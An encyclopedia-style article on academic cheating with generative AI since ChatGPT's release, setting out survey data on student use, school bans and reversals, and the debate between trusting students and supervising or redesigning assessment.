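# Cheating with generative AI since ChatGPT: can students and teachers be trusted to use it honestly?

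## What ChatGPT changed for schoolwork

Cheating with generative AI means handing in schoolwork that an AI system did, in whole or in part, when the rules for that work forbid it. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot (a program that answers typed messages) that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Cheating, which university regulations call academic misconduct, is much older and means breaking an institution's or teacher's rules on how students may do assessed work. Since ChatGPT's release, schools and universities have disagreed about whether they can still trust students to write their own essays. The question of trust also applies to teachers, who have the same tools.

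### What a student could do with it in late 2022

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece. A student could paste in an essay question on the causes of the First World War, ask for 800 words, and get an answer with an introduction, an argument and a conclusion. With one more message, the student could have it made shorter or plainer, or have a counterargument added. Students could get answers to take-home exam questions in the same way.

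The television station KTVZ described ChatGPT's essays as convincing-sounding but sometimes factually wrong, and said they were free and took seconds to produce. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported that the program could write in particular styles and with nearly perfect grammar, unless the user asked for mistakes. A student worried about looking too polished could therefore request some. ChatGPT also made mistakes without being asked, including drawing wrong conclusions, but these were weak evidence of cheating because students make mistakes too.

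### Copying, paying and prompting

Schools already had names for two ways of handing in work that is not one's own. Plagiarism is passing off someone else's words or ideas as one's own, and it needs an original, such as a website, a book or a classmate's essay. Students can plagiarize by accident, through careless notes or a missing citation. Contract cheating is getting a third party to do the work when the rules forbid this. Because nobody does that by accident, the guidance in the University of Aberdeen's *Contract Cheating* sets a harsher penalty for it.

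The typical contract cheat buys from an essay mill, a business that sells custom-written assignments. But money need not change hands. TEQSA's *What is contract cheating?*, a page by Australia's higher-education regulator, extends the term to work by relatives and acquaintances, to unauthorised file-sharing sites and to sending someone else to sit an exam. (Usage varies. In QAA's *Contracting to Cheat in Higher Education* (2022), Britain's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education uses "plagiarism" as a broad heading that takes in contract cheating.)

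An AI-written essay fits neither definition well, because there is no original for a teacher to find and no other person wrote it. In effect it is closer to contract cheating, since the student hands over the whole assignment and gets back custom work. QAA put the price of a bought assignment at as little as £20, and warned that some essay mills later blackmailed customers by threatening to tell their university unless they paid more. England outlawed selling and advertising these services only in April 2022. Seven months later, a student could get something roughly comparable for free from a lawful website, without anyone else knowing.

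Text-matching software, which universities and many schools use to find passages in submissions that also appear elsewhere, did not help much either. QAA had already warned that such software is less effective against custom-written work, and a chatbot's answer is custom-written every time. Government Technology reported that a teacher named Couture ran his students' work through plagiarism software in January 2023 and found nothing. He later suspected that they had used ChatGPT, but the software could not show whether they had.

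### Why homework and essays were the exposed part

When teachers mark unsupervised work (homework, essays, projects, take-home exams, and unmonitored online tests), they have to assume that the student did it, because they don't see the student working as they would in a supervised exam.

That assumption was shaky before 2022. Donald McCabe began surveying American students about cheating in 1990, and between 2002 and 2015 he and his colleagues surveyed about 71,300 undergraduates. According to Jacksonville University's *Did you know?*, 39 percent admitted to cheating on tests and 62 percent to cheating on written assignments. Among some 17,000 graduate students, the figures were 17 and 40 percent. Part of the gap is probably because a few uncited sentences can count as cheating on a written assignment. Still, written work was already more vulnerable to cheating than tests, and it was protected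 largely by inconvenience. A student had to find a source and disguise it, or find a willing writer and usually pay, and ChatGPT removed most of that inconvenience at once.

### How much students cheated before ChatGPT

The most-quoted figures on cheating in American high schools come from Challenge Success, a school-reform nonprofit affiliated with Stanford's Graduate School of Education that has surveyed students for more than 15 years. Its co-founder Denise Pope said in an interview with Spector (2023), *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?*, that for years before ChatGPT, 60 to 70 percent of students reported at least one cheating behaviour in the previous month.

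"At least one cheating behaviour" can mean many different things. Challenge Success' *Insights into How & Why Students Cheat* describes how the survey worked in autumn 2018. Students saw a list of 12 behaviours and marked whether they had done each one never, once, two to three times, or four or more times in the past month. Doing any of them once was enough to count. The list included using a forbidden cheat sheet in a test and copying text word for word without citing it, but also working with others on an assignment that the teacher had set as individual work. At the 15 high-performing schools in that round, 79 percent of 16,054 students had done at least one of the 12, and collective cheating was more common than solitary cheating. A figure of 60 or 70 percent may therefore include many students who did nothing worse than work on a problem set with a friend, so it does not show that two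 in three were getting someone else to write their essays.

The number also depends heavily on the period covered. In Challenge Success' survey of over 1,400 high-school students, reported in *Cheat or Be Cheated?* (2012), 97 percent admitted to cheating at least once in the past year and 75 percent to cheating four or more times. The International Center for Academic Integrity's *Facts & Statistics* summarises McCabe's surveys of more than 70,000 high-school students, in which 64 percent admitted to cheating on a test, 58 percent to plagiarism and 95 percent to some form of cheating, including copying homework.

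Journalists often cite the 64 percent and the 60 to 70 percent together as if they confirmed each other, as Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* does. The match is partly a coincidence, because the first figure covers only tests and the second covers any of a dozen acts within a month. Journalists also tend to get the date wrong. Fortune (2026) dates McCabe's high-school figures to 2020, but the surveys ran from 2002 to 2015.

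Surveys by the Josephson Institute of Ethics are a better guide to the trend. The institute asked large national samples of students whether they had cheated on a test in the past year. In 2008, 64 percent of 29,000 students said yes, according to Education Week's *More Teens Lie, Cheat, and Steal* (2008). The share fell to 59 percent in 2010 and 51 percent in 2012, according to HuffPost's *Cheating, Lying And Stealing Among High School Students Is On The Decline*. Admitted cheating was therefore high before ChatGPT, but on this measure it fell while smartphones were spreading fast. All of these numbers are self-reported. Pope told Spector that students in follow-up focus groups found the figures accurate, and that if anything students understate how often they cheat.

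### The first bans, and New York's reversal

Several large American school districts blocked ChatGPT. Los Angeles did so in December 2022 to "protect academic honesty" while it assessed risks and benefits, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. Seattle blocked it the same month, and a spokesman told GeekWire that the district "requires original thought and work from students." New York City, the largest school system in the country, confirmed its block on 3 January 2023, citing "negative impacts on student learning" and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content. The city did not mention cheating in its statement, although cheating dominated the public argument. Chicago and Philadelphia did not block the site.

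The blocks applied only to school devices and school networks. Students could still open ChatGPT on their phones or at home, where they do the kind of work that is exposed to cheating. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist quoted by GeekWire at the time, thought bans were pointless for this reason. He advised schools to treat chatbots like calculators, allowing them for some assignments and not for others, and to assume that students were using them unless they were supervised in person with their devices put away.

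New York City changed course on 18 May 2023. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, schools chancellor David Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where understanding it was crucial. He promised teachers a toolkit and examples from schools already using it. He did not say explicitly that the block was over, but Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023) reported the same day that the city had lifted it. Banks maintained that the initial caution had been justified. He argued that the reversal would prepare students for work and help share the benefits fairly, but did not claim that the cheating problem had been solved.

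### How many students use AI now

In 2022, ChatGPT took typed text and answered in text, but current chatbots can read a photographed worksheet, search the web, write and run computer code, and make images and audio. AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks by themselves, are a bigger change. An agent with access to a browser can work through an online course while the student does something else, which is a problem for anyone designing an online assessment.

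Use has grown as well. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 13 percent of US teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26 percent in 2024. Its next survey reached 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported that 54 percent of them had used chatbots to get help with schoolwork. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) called this double the rate of a year earlier. But the earlier question was about ChatGPT alone and the later one was about any chatbot, so some of the rise comes from the wording, though the published figures don't show how much.

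Much of this use was light. In the 2025 survey, 10 percent of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21 percent did some of it that way and 23 percent a little. Another 45 percent did not use chatbots for schoolwork.

AI use is much more common among British undergraduates, whom the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank, has polled every year since 2024. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), based on 1,054 full-time students polled in December 2025, found that 95 percent used AI in at least one way, up from 66 percent in the 2024 survey and 92 percent in 2025. These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because the question covers AI for any purpose, including hobbies and paid work, and counts tools such as Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions. HEPI also changed its polling company after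 the first year. The more useful figure is the share using generative AI to prepare assessed work, which rose from just over half in 2024 to 89 percent in 2025 and 94 percent in 2026. Even with generous allowance for the change of pollster, AI has become an ordinary part of British students' coursework.

### Use is not the same as misuse

None of these percentages measures cheating, because AI use is misuse only when it breaks the rules for the piece of work, and some courses now encourage or require students to use AI. Three cases illustrate the difficulty.

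In the first, a student who does not understand osmosis asks a chatbot to explain it, closes the window and writes the lab report alone. This is much like asking a tutor, and few teachers would object outside an exam. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 61 percent of students had used AI to explain concepts when preparing assessed work. Only 58 percent called it acceptable, which suggests a fair number of students are unsure about even the mildest help.

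In the second, a student writes a clumsy paragraph and asks the chatbot to rewrite it. The result expresses the student's ideas in the chatbot's sentences. That may not matter in a physics report, but in a composition or foreign language class the teacher is marking the sentences. About 35 percent of the American teenagers in McClain and colleagues' survey had used a chatbot to help edit something they wrote for school. Whether they misused it depends on what their teachers had allowed. Pope pointed out to Spector that schools never treated help from a parent or tutor as cheating, and that students wonder why the same help from a chatbot should be any different.

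In the third case, the chatbot writes the whole essay and the student hands it in. This is misuse under almost any rule, unless the assignment calls for it. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), a survey of students at three American high schools, found that most did not think a chatbot should be allowed to write an entire paper, though they supported using one to get started or to explain new concepts.

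HEPI's survey has no question that isolates this third case. In response to the closest question, 12 percent of students said they had ever put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. That text could be a whole essay or one permitted sentence. In response to another question, 25 percent said they had edited AI-generated text before including it, which would cover an essay that a chatbot wrote and a student lightly touched up.

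## The case for trusting students and teaching them to use AI

Denise Pope, the Challenge Success co-founder, and her Stanford colleague Victor Lee, who develops AI lessons for high schools, think students cheat mostly for reasons that have little to do with technology. They believe schools will achieve more by addressing those reasons and teaching students to use AI well than by policing its use, though figures like these make some educators want to catch more students.

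### Why students cheat

Pope gave Spector several reasons why students cheat. Some don't understand the material and can't get help. Some have more homework than they have time for, or see it as busywork. Many know that cheating is wrong but don't want to let their families down with a low grade. Toppo (2026) reports in *The End of Homework?* that Justin Reich, who directs a teaching laboratory at MIT, has found much the same. Students typically tell researchers that the assignment didn't seem worth their time, or that they got stuck and had nobody to ask.

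Lee wrote in Vox that students also find cheating more acceptable if they think everyone around them is doing it, or if the teacher doesn't seem to care what they get out of the class. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey, about six in ten teenagers believed that students at their school regularly used AI to cheat, Education Week (2026) reported.

Pope therefore treats cheating as a symptom. She told Spector that students are less likely to cheat when they feel they belong at school and see a purpose in their classes, and that strengthening both will probably work better than "taking a hard line on AI." But she and Lee cite no experiment in which a school improved belonging and cheating then fell, so it is hard to say how much cheating this could prevent. The link could also partly run the other way, since failing and cheating may make students feel less at home in school.

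They and Sarah Miles, Challenge Success' research director, wrote in the education magazine Kappan that schools should write their AI rules with students, keep the rules consistent between teachers, and ask students why they want to use AI for a task. Pope also recommends a "homework audit", in which teachers check whether each assignment makes students do the thinking. Toppo reported that Pope suggests having students start their homework in class, because within ten minutes the teacher can see who has finished and who is stuck.

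Dagtekin and Erkalkan (2026), in *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI*, reviewed 16 texts on why university students misuse AI. Their findings partly support this picture, although belonging is not among the causes they list. Three causes came up most often: moral disengagement, the influence of peers and unclear rules. Moral disengagement means persuading oneself that a wrong act is harmless or normal, for example by thinking of undisclosed AI rewriting as mere efficiency. Low confidence and pressure from grades or deadlines also came up frequently, usually as conditions that made students under stress rely on AI too much.

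Dagtekin and Erkalkan collected no new data, and they chose texts for relevance without formal screening. Their ranking therefore shows which causes researchers have written about most, which may not be the ones that matter most. They conclude that clear guidance for each assignment, ethics teaching and better-designed assessments seem to reduce misuse more than detection alone does. This is consistent with Pope and Lee's recommendations, but it is an interpretation of a new body of research, and nobody has yet tested all three measures together.

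### The argument for trust

Pope and Lee do not set out a formal argument, but they and others who favour trust rely on roughly these premises:

1. Most students want to learn.
2. Most students already think it is wrong to have a chatbot write a whole paper.
3. Suspicion damages the relationship between students and teachers, and students are more honest when that relationship is good.
4. Students will need to use AI well after they leave school.

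If all of this is right, a school that concentrates on catching cheats spends most of its effort on a minority of students, makes the rest less willing to be open, and teaches no one how to use AI.

The evidence that students want to learn comes largely from their worries about AI. In October 2025, a committee at Brown University in Rhode Island invited comments on AI. Its report, *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), found that 88 percent of the undergraduates who responded were concerned about what AI would do to their learning, as were 78 percent of those who used it every day. Only 147 undergraduates responded, all volunteers, and the committee warned against treating them as representative. Students who worry about learning may still skip it. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era*, a 2026 survey of about 1,000 American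 teenagers, 70 percent used AI for schoolwork, and nearly two thirds of those said they used it in ways that offload critical thinking.

Students' objection to AI-written papers seems real too, but it has limits. Lee, Pope and Miles reported in Kappan that nine in ten high-school students did not admit to having AI do a whole paper, but conceded that the other tenth is a lot for a teacher with as many as 150 students. The wording of the question also matters. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey about AI in computing courses, asked whether it was ethical to generate an entire assignment and submit it after understanding it. About 35 percent of high-school students and 8 percent of university students thought it was.

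Much of the testimony from teachers and students suggests that suspicion does harm. Brookings' *When teachers lose trust in student work* (2026) reported that in 2024 more than half of American public-school teachers of grades 6 to 12 said AI had made them more distrustful of students' work. Many instructors told a committee at MIT (2026) that policing AI use was harming their connection with students, while students feared false accusations. Lee, Pope and Miles heard of students who began using AI to alter their writing after teachers wrongly accused them, so that it would not happen again. This makes it plausible that suspicion damages relationships, but it is weaker evidence that suspicion increases cheating overall. Some of the teachers' distrust may also be a reaction to real cheating. Still, students seem to want more openness. *Are students really cheating their way through college?*,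 in which Vee drew on surveys and focus groups at her own university, found that students wanted to talk to their instructors about AI.

Lee compares teaching students about AI to driver's education, because AI is both useful and dangerous. In an autumn 2025 survey at MIT, more than two thirds of student respondents thought AI would be important in their careers, but only 25 percent felt that MIT was preparing them adequately to use it. The MIT committee wants students to learn how to specify a problem, how to check an answer, and when not to use AI. Such lessons are still scarce in schools. Many teenagers surveyed by Common Sense Media (2026) said that AI literacy (knowing what AI can do and when to use it) had hardly come up in class, and many did not understand their school's AI rules.

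Lee, Pope and Miles hope that such teaching will also reduce misuse, and cite research linking greater AI literacy with less use. *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it will, because some students used AI even though they felt that they lost a chance to learn by doing so. The students had about three weeks for an essay that most said took a couple of days, but many put it off or had other work, and around half said time pressure affected how they used AI. A lighter workload would have helped some of them, but perhaps not the ones who put the essay off.

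Students' need to learn about AI also does not determine how schools should grade them. A school can teach students to use a chatbot and still give them supervised exams.

### Tutors, parents and fairness

Pope's students' comparison of a chatbot to a parent or tutor also raises a question of fairness, because some students have no parent or tutor who can help them. Suppose Anna's mother can go through her essay with her, but Ben has nobody at home who can. If their school bans chatbots, Ben loses his source of help while Anna can still ask her mother.

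The argument covers only help that would be fair if a person gave it. Brown University's committee proposed that test as a starting point for its own rules. A student could reasonably ask a roommate to read a term paper and flag confusing passages. Asking a professor at another university for a custom outline would generally be wrong, and paying a service to solve a take-home exam problem would be completely unacceptable. A chatbot can do all three in the same conversation, so students need to know which kinds of help are allowed.

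Unequal help at home is also a reason to move graded work into the classroom, where neither Anna nor Ben gets that help. And AI may not close the gap. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at UC Berkeley, surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in spring 2024. He told Kapoor that low-income students, women and students from underrepresented racial groups used AI less, and that he expects the social and racial gaps to widen as newer models cost more. If Anna's family pays for a better chatbot, allowing AI could help her more than it helps Ben.

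### Brown's advice on punishment

Brown's committee of 13 faculty and staff members published its report in July 2026. The last of the report's ten guiding principles is "De-emphasize punishment." The committee addressed this principle to the university, which it said should avoid "highly restrictive and punitive rules" on AI, although Yisu (2026), in *AI × Learning*, a newsletter from Duke Kunshan University, described it as a recommendation to faculty. The committee argued that nobody can check with complete accuracy whether a student has used AI, that norms will probably change, and that moving beyond punishment makes open discussion possible.

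The point about open discussion is the most persuasive of these. A student who expects a disciplinary charge has little reason to tell a teacher how she used a chatbot, and the committee cited research linking punitive or unclear policies with secrecy and shame. The point about accuracy is weaker, because universities punish other kinds of cheating without complete certainty. Difficulty of proof is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but not to go easy on a student who admits to handing in a chatbot's essay.

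The committee was also stricter than its slogan suggests. It wanted Brown to enforce "bright lines around misuse", publish baseline rules for AI and update its academic codes. Brown has since set up a second committee to work on the baseline rules. But Roberto Serrano, a Brown economist whose class did far better on a take-home exam than in person, called the university's response "meek", according to Yisu.

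### Incentives that schools created

Some people who favour trust put much of the blame for cheating on schools and universities. MIT's committee argued that heavy course loads and extracurricular activities push students to put efficiency first, and that having AI do the work is the most efficient option. It imagined an MIT without grades, where it thought many of the incentives to cheat with AI would disappear. It also opposed limits on the number of top grades, arguing that competition for scarce As would make shortcuts more tempting. Higher Ed Dive reported that Harvard will start capping As in autumn 2027, which may provide a rough test of this prediction.

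Reich also complains that school homework is often graded for completion rather than thinking. He told Toppo that this arrangement was always fragile and that AI has exposed it. Staff at Northern Illinois University advise instructors to ask whether they have an AI problem or a homework design problem. They call AI use "structurally incentivized" when an assignment is purely procedural or identical to textbook problems online.

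These incentives help explain cheating but don't excuse it. Students chose some of those packed schedules themselves, and employers would learn less from a degree without grades. MIT's committee did not propose abolishing grades. It preferred supervised in-person exams to online monitoring software and wanted MIT to be better prepared to handle serious violations.

### The same motives with less effort

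The weakest part of the case for trust is the inference that cheating won't grow because students' motives haven't changed. Whether a student cheats also depends on the effort and risk involved, and chatbots have sharply reduced both. Some students who used to find cheating too much trouble will presumably now do it, even though they are under no more pressure than before.

In interviews for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), some programming students said that AI had not changed what they wanted and had only given them a faster way to get it. Even well-motivated students felt drawn to it when stuck or short of time. Chirikov told Kapoor that pressure for grades and easy tools create a "perfect storm", because a student can replace an all-nighter with less than 30 minutes' work. Reich sees the same problem in AI tutors, which put a button for careful teaching next to one that does everything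 for the student.

Pope replies that cheating was already easy. Long before ChatGPT, copying a classmate's homework took little effort and was the form of cheating students admitted to most often. She told Toppo that students are swapping one shortcut for another. Her organisation, Challenge Success, conceded in *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) that AI makes cheating easier to do and harder to detect. But most forms of cheating stayed stable in its surveys between early 2024 and autumn 2025. Unauthorised AI use rose slightly, while copying homework and working together on individual assignments became less common.

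This is a good reply for problem sets, where a friend's answers were nearly as convenient as a chatbot's. It is less convincing for essays, because handing in a friend's essay to the same teacher was always risky. Cheating could also have become more serious without the total changing, if students now outsource whole essays where they once compared answers. These surveys began more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they would miss any jump in the first year, although earlier Stanford-led surveys comparing the periods before and after the release found no overall rise. Lee himself told Spector in 2023 that the pattern might change as students got used to the technology.

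Lee also argues that AI is not going away and that blocking it has not worked. If schools can't make cheating at home difficult again, they can at least give students fewer reasons to cheat. But schools do not have to base grades on work students do at home, and supervising that work would restore much of the effort and risk that chatbots removed from cheating.

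## The case for checking instead of trusting

Teachers who don't want to rely on students' honesty disagree about what to do instead. Some want to investigate suspected cheating and punish it. Others would rather watch students work, so there is less to investigate. A third group, mostly researchers on assessment, think schools should worry less about honesty and more about what a mark proves.

### Unenforced rules and honest students

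Many teachers say they don't want to police their students. In *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*, the philosopher Kumar (2026) sympathises, but argues that teachers who set rules and then choose not to enforce them harm honest students.

Cheating hurts honest students most directly where teachers grade on a curve. In The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026), a student says that only 30 or 40 percent get an A in many economics classes at Brown. A student who cheats her way into that group pushes someone else out. Without a curve, cheating doesn't lower anyone else's mark, but honest students still suffer if employers stop believing transcripts, which Kumar expects to happen unless universities act. He also says that students shop for courses whose instructors are easy to fool. If so, careful instructors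 may lose students.

Lee's point that students find cheating more acceptable when they think everyone does it also supports enforcement. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Why Do Students Engage in Academic Misconduct?* cites research finding that students are more likely to cheat if their peers do so without consequences.

In *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating*, Sarat (2026), who teaches at Amherst College, compares cheating to a bad habit that students give up slowly, with a support programme and "clear, severe consequences when they are caught." Sarat complains that few colleges offer such a programme and many instructors never report the cheating they find.

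Kumar wants universities to run essays through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, unless the professor opts out. A student whose essay was flagged would redo the assignment, and repeated flags could lead to disciplinary action. An innocent student who was flagged once would lose some time but wouldn't fail the course. However, a student caught cheating for the first time would only have to write the essay they had avoided writing, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the penalties for repeated flags. The plan also depends on Pangram almost never being wrong, which Kumar believes and many universities don't.

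Teachers who are willing to enforce the rules often can't prove that a student broke them. A Brown instructor named Culiuc told The Brown Daily Herald (2024) that she often had to ignore blatant cheating for "lack of admissible evidence." Rebekah Fitzsimmons, who chairs a faculty committee on AI at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that AI use is hard to spot and even harder to prove, and that students often don't know they have broken a rule. One student who was learning English wrote an assignment in his own language and translated it with DeepL, an AI translation tool. He didn't realise that DeepL had also changed his wording, and a detector flagged the result. Cases like his are a reason to investigate suspicious work before punishing anyone, rather than ignore it, since an investigation is how a teacher would find out about the translation tool.

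Putting enforcement first can also damage teachers' relationships with students, as Duke University's *Authentic Assessment over Surveillance* (2025) warns.

Some professors who report cheating say their universities don't want to hear about it. Serrano, the Brown economist, sent his evidence to the dean of the college and the provost, and neither replied at first, according to *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026). In Britain, Andy Hamilton resigned in mid-2026 as chair of Durham University's philosophy examiners, a post he had held since 2016. He wrote in The Spectator's *Why isn’t Durham University taking AI cheating seriously?* (2026) that universities had not recognised a crisis and that he wanted to hold their vice-chancellors to account. The university called the article "scurrilous and inaccurate" and said Hamilton had taken no part in its extensive work on AI.

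### Watching students work

Serrano has since stopped relying on unsupervised work. Homework will not count towards grades in his courses, and he has given up take-home exams for good. He had set one in March 2026 only because a shooting at Brown the previous December had left some students too traumatised to sit in a classroom. His students had signed Brown's honour code, and after seeing their improbably high scores, he reminded them of it and said, "Sadly, that's the value of your signature." He told Gioino that take-home exams make it too easy to give in to temptation.

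Supervision can be justified even if most students are honest. Suppose 30 students hand in excellent take-home essays, and chatbots wrote six of them. If the teacher can't tell which six, each essay she accepts as a student's own has a one in five chance of being a chatbot's. The 24 honest students have no way to show that they wrote their essays, but in a supervised exam they can show that their work is their own.

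Supervision also makes sense under a sympathetic account of why students cheat. Love Wallace, the associate dean who reviews misconduct allegations at Brown, told The Brown Daily Herald that students almost never cheat out of malice, and that cheating is generally a split-second decision by someone under immense pressure. Pope would respond by reducing the pressure. But a student working at home can make that decision at any time, and an exam with a teacher in the room removes most of the opportunity.

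Other economists at Brown have reached similar conclusions. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson saw perfect homework followed by poor test results, so he reduced the weight of homework. After hearing about Serrano's class, he also ruled out take-home exams for the foreseeable future. Sylvia Kuo noticed possible AI use even in homework she grades for effort. If she is right, lowering the stakes won't be enough to get students to do the work themselves. Culiuc had gone back to in-person exams earlier. Some students wrote in her evaluations that take-home exams had made them engage less with the material, and some wrote that they had watched classmates cheat but felt unable to say anything.

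Kumar now bases most of the grade in his lower-level courses on in-class essay exams. He still assigns take-home essays as practice but grades them only for completion. Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches at New York University, told Fortune (2026) that he no longer trusts that written assignments result from actual thinking, and that he wants to pair each one with an oral exam conducted by an AI voice agent.

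Kumar adds that teachers who hate treating students with suspicion should welcome supervised exams, because they make suspicion unnecessary. But when Oberlin College in Ohio decided to let professors watch exams, student Charlie McLaughlin wrote in the student newspaper that the college clearly "doesn't trust us to learn to be adults with integrity." Sarat reports that McLaughlin also conceded that students might not deserve that trust.

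### Princeton's students ask for proctors

Much of the pressure for supervision at Princeton University came from students. From 1893, no proctors supervised Princeton's in-class exams. Students pledged not to cheat and accepted a duty to report anyone who did. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026), a set of memos by two of the university's deans, describes why many students and teachers thought this was no longer working. Cheating on a small device is hard for classmates to see. Students who did see it were reluctant to report it openly because they feared being shamed by their peers on social media, and the university struggled to follow up anonymous reports. Gordin reasoned that there is no check at all if students won't report each other and nobody else is in the room.

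AACRAO, an association of university registrars and admissions officers, quoted Princeton professor Kim Lane Scheppele as saying that much of the demand for proctoring came from students who felt they could no longer enforce the honor code. Entrepreneur's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years* reported that Nadia Makuc, who had led the student committee that hears cases, believed most students supported proctoring because it spared them from turning in their peers.

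*After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports a survey of 806 students in which 50.1 percent favoured proctored exams and 44.9 percent opposed them. That may be too narrow a majority to say that most students want proctoring. Some opponents thought that students should behave honourably and that students and faculty should trust each other. Princeton's faculty approved the change in May 2026 with one vote against. Stanford University has been more cautious, permitting proctoring without requiring it.

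Gordin did not expect proctors to eliminate cheating, and a teacher's presence does little to prevent it if the teacher isn't paying attention. One of Kumar's students told him about sitting in the back row of a large lecture hall during an in-class assessment and seeing many classmates use ChatGPT on their phones.

Exams can also be a poor way to find out what students can do. Some educators told Axios that handwritten tests don't show students' best work and put many at a disadvantage (*Blue books make an "out of step" campus comeback*, 2026). Kumar uses handwritten exams himself but calls them far from ideal, because students think better when they can edit on a screen. He wants universities to buy software that blocks the internet on students' laptops during an exam.

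### What a mark is for

In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue that the debate pays too much attention to students' morals. They focus on validity, the degree to which a mark shows what a student knows or can do.

Dawson and colleagues begin by asking why cheating is wrong. The reason they find most convincing is that universities certify to the public what their graduates can do, and cheating makes the certificate unreliable. They find two other common reasons less convincing. The first is that cheating gives cheats an unfair advantage, which they say treats education as a race. Where students pass by meeting a fixed standard, one student's unearned grade shouldn't affect another's (though they concede that unqualified graduates devalue everyone's degree). The second is that cheats don't learn, but hobbies and part-time jobs also take time away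 from learning, and nobody punishes students for those.

On this view, a student who does a task in a way that makes the mark meaningless gets no credit for it, though she may be allowed to try again. Dawson and colleagues call withholding credit "simply assessment, not punishment." They also think institutions shouldn't set rules that students will probably break, because the marks then rest on the false assumption that everyone obeyed.

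Withholding credit is harsher than it sounds. Dawson and colleagues have in mind a student who was found to have broken the conditions, but their reasoning seems to apply equally when a teacher only has doubts, since a mark the teacher can't vouch for is of little use whether or not the student cheated. An honest student could then lose credit without proof that she did anything wrong. A quick chance to show her ability another way would repair most of the damage, and the case for withholding credit is much weaker without it.

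Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, apply the same thinking to rules about AI. They distinguish discursive changes to an assessment, which only tell students what they may do, from structural changes, which alter the task itself so that its success doesn't depend on students following instructions. Many universities use "traffic light" schemes that tell students how much AI each assignment allows. Corbin and colleagues say these schemes create an "enforcement illusion," because cameras and police officers can catch a driver who runs a red light, but probably nobody is watching a student who ignores a red label at home.

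They don't want to supervise everything. The blog post *Universities' (and teachers') cheap talk on generative AI and assessment* (2025) quotes some of their alternatives, such as having students discuss an essay live while they are still writing it, or setting later tasks that build on a student's earlier work. In the United States, Chirikov and Rene Kizilcec of Cornell University also argue that assessment has to work even if some students are dishonest. Chrysanthos Dellarocas makes the same argument in Boston University's *AI Will Break Assessment Before It Fixes It* (2026). He favours tracking how students think, revise and use feedback, but warns that this may widen the gap between richer and poorer institutions.

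Carrigan (2026) objects that stating expectations does more than Corbin and colleagues think. It lets students and teachers discuss AI, allows norms to develop, and helps universities target their misconduct procedures more precisely. He seems right. A clear rule about translation tools might have been enough for the Carnegie Mellon student who used DeepL. But such a rule works only on students who want to follow it, and employers who read a transcript can't tell which students did.

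Kumar disagrees with Corbin and colleagues on a more basic point. Corbin and colleagues say that without reliable detection, a ban on AI depends entirely on students' compliance. If Pangram is as accurate as Kumar believes, teachers can enforce a ban on AI in take-home essays and have less reason to replace them.

Someone who cares about validity might still prefer take-home work to exams. Dawson and colleagues point out that a take-home project may resemble the skill being assessed more closely than a secure multiple-choice test does, even if some students cheat on the project. They also cite a 2021 study that found more third-party cheating in exams than in assignments, although that was before ChatGPT changed the comparison.

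The validity argument is least satisfying when honesty is treated as valuable in itself. Dawson and colleagues suggest that a course that wants ethical graduates should assess ethical conduct. But they also observe that a student who behaves well in an exam for fear of getting caught hasn't demonstrated integrity. To learn whether students are honest, a university would have to leave them unwatched some of the time, which is close to what Princeton's 44.9 percent wanted to keep.

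### Banning AI to protect the practice

Teachers set much of their students' work as practice, and banning AI from that work can make sense even if the mark hardly matters. In *How to Justify an AI Ban in Your Classroom*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, Lin (2025) explains why he prohibits AI in his courses at California Polytechnic State University. He also wrote an essay of more than 12,000 words to persuade his students that he was right.

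The educational argument is clearest in the comments under his post. A commenter signing as MAK wrote that no first-year student's essay on Plato's cave will change how scholars understand the text. The student writes it to develop her mind, much as people lift weights to build muscle rather than to move the barbell. Even an excellent chatbot essay is useless for that purpose. Eddy Nahmias, who bans chatbots in all his courses, added that he wants to learn what his students think and doesn't care what a chatbot "thinks."

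This is a convincing reason not to let a chatbot write the essay, but a less convincing reason to forbid all help. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter, pointed out that many gyms sensibly have machines, which can train particular muscles as long as the client still works hard. Lin accepts that a teacher could allow only some uses, but he chose a complete ban because it is simple, avoids mixed messages and leaves less room for abuse.

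Lin also answers students who say they will need AI at work. He argues that if employers wanted only the ability to operate AI, almost anyone could do the job and the pay would be miserable. He adds that workers also need word processors and spreadsheets, but a philosophy course doesn't teach those. This second point answers only the demand that every course teach AI. Lin himself says that a school that thinks AI literacy is vital could create a separate class for it.

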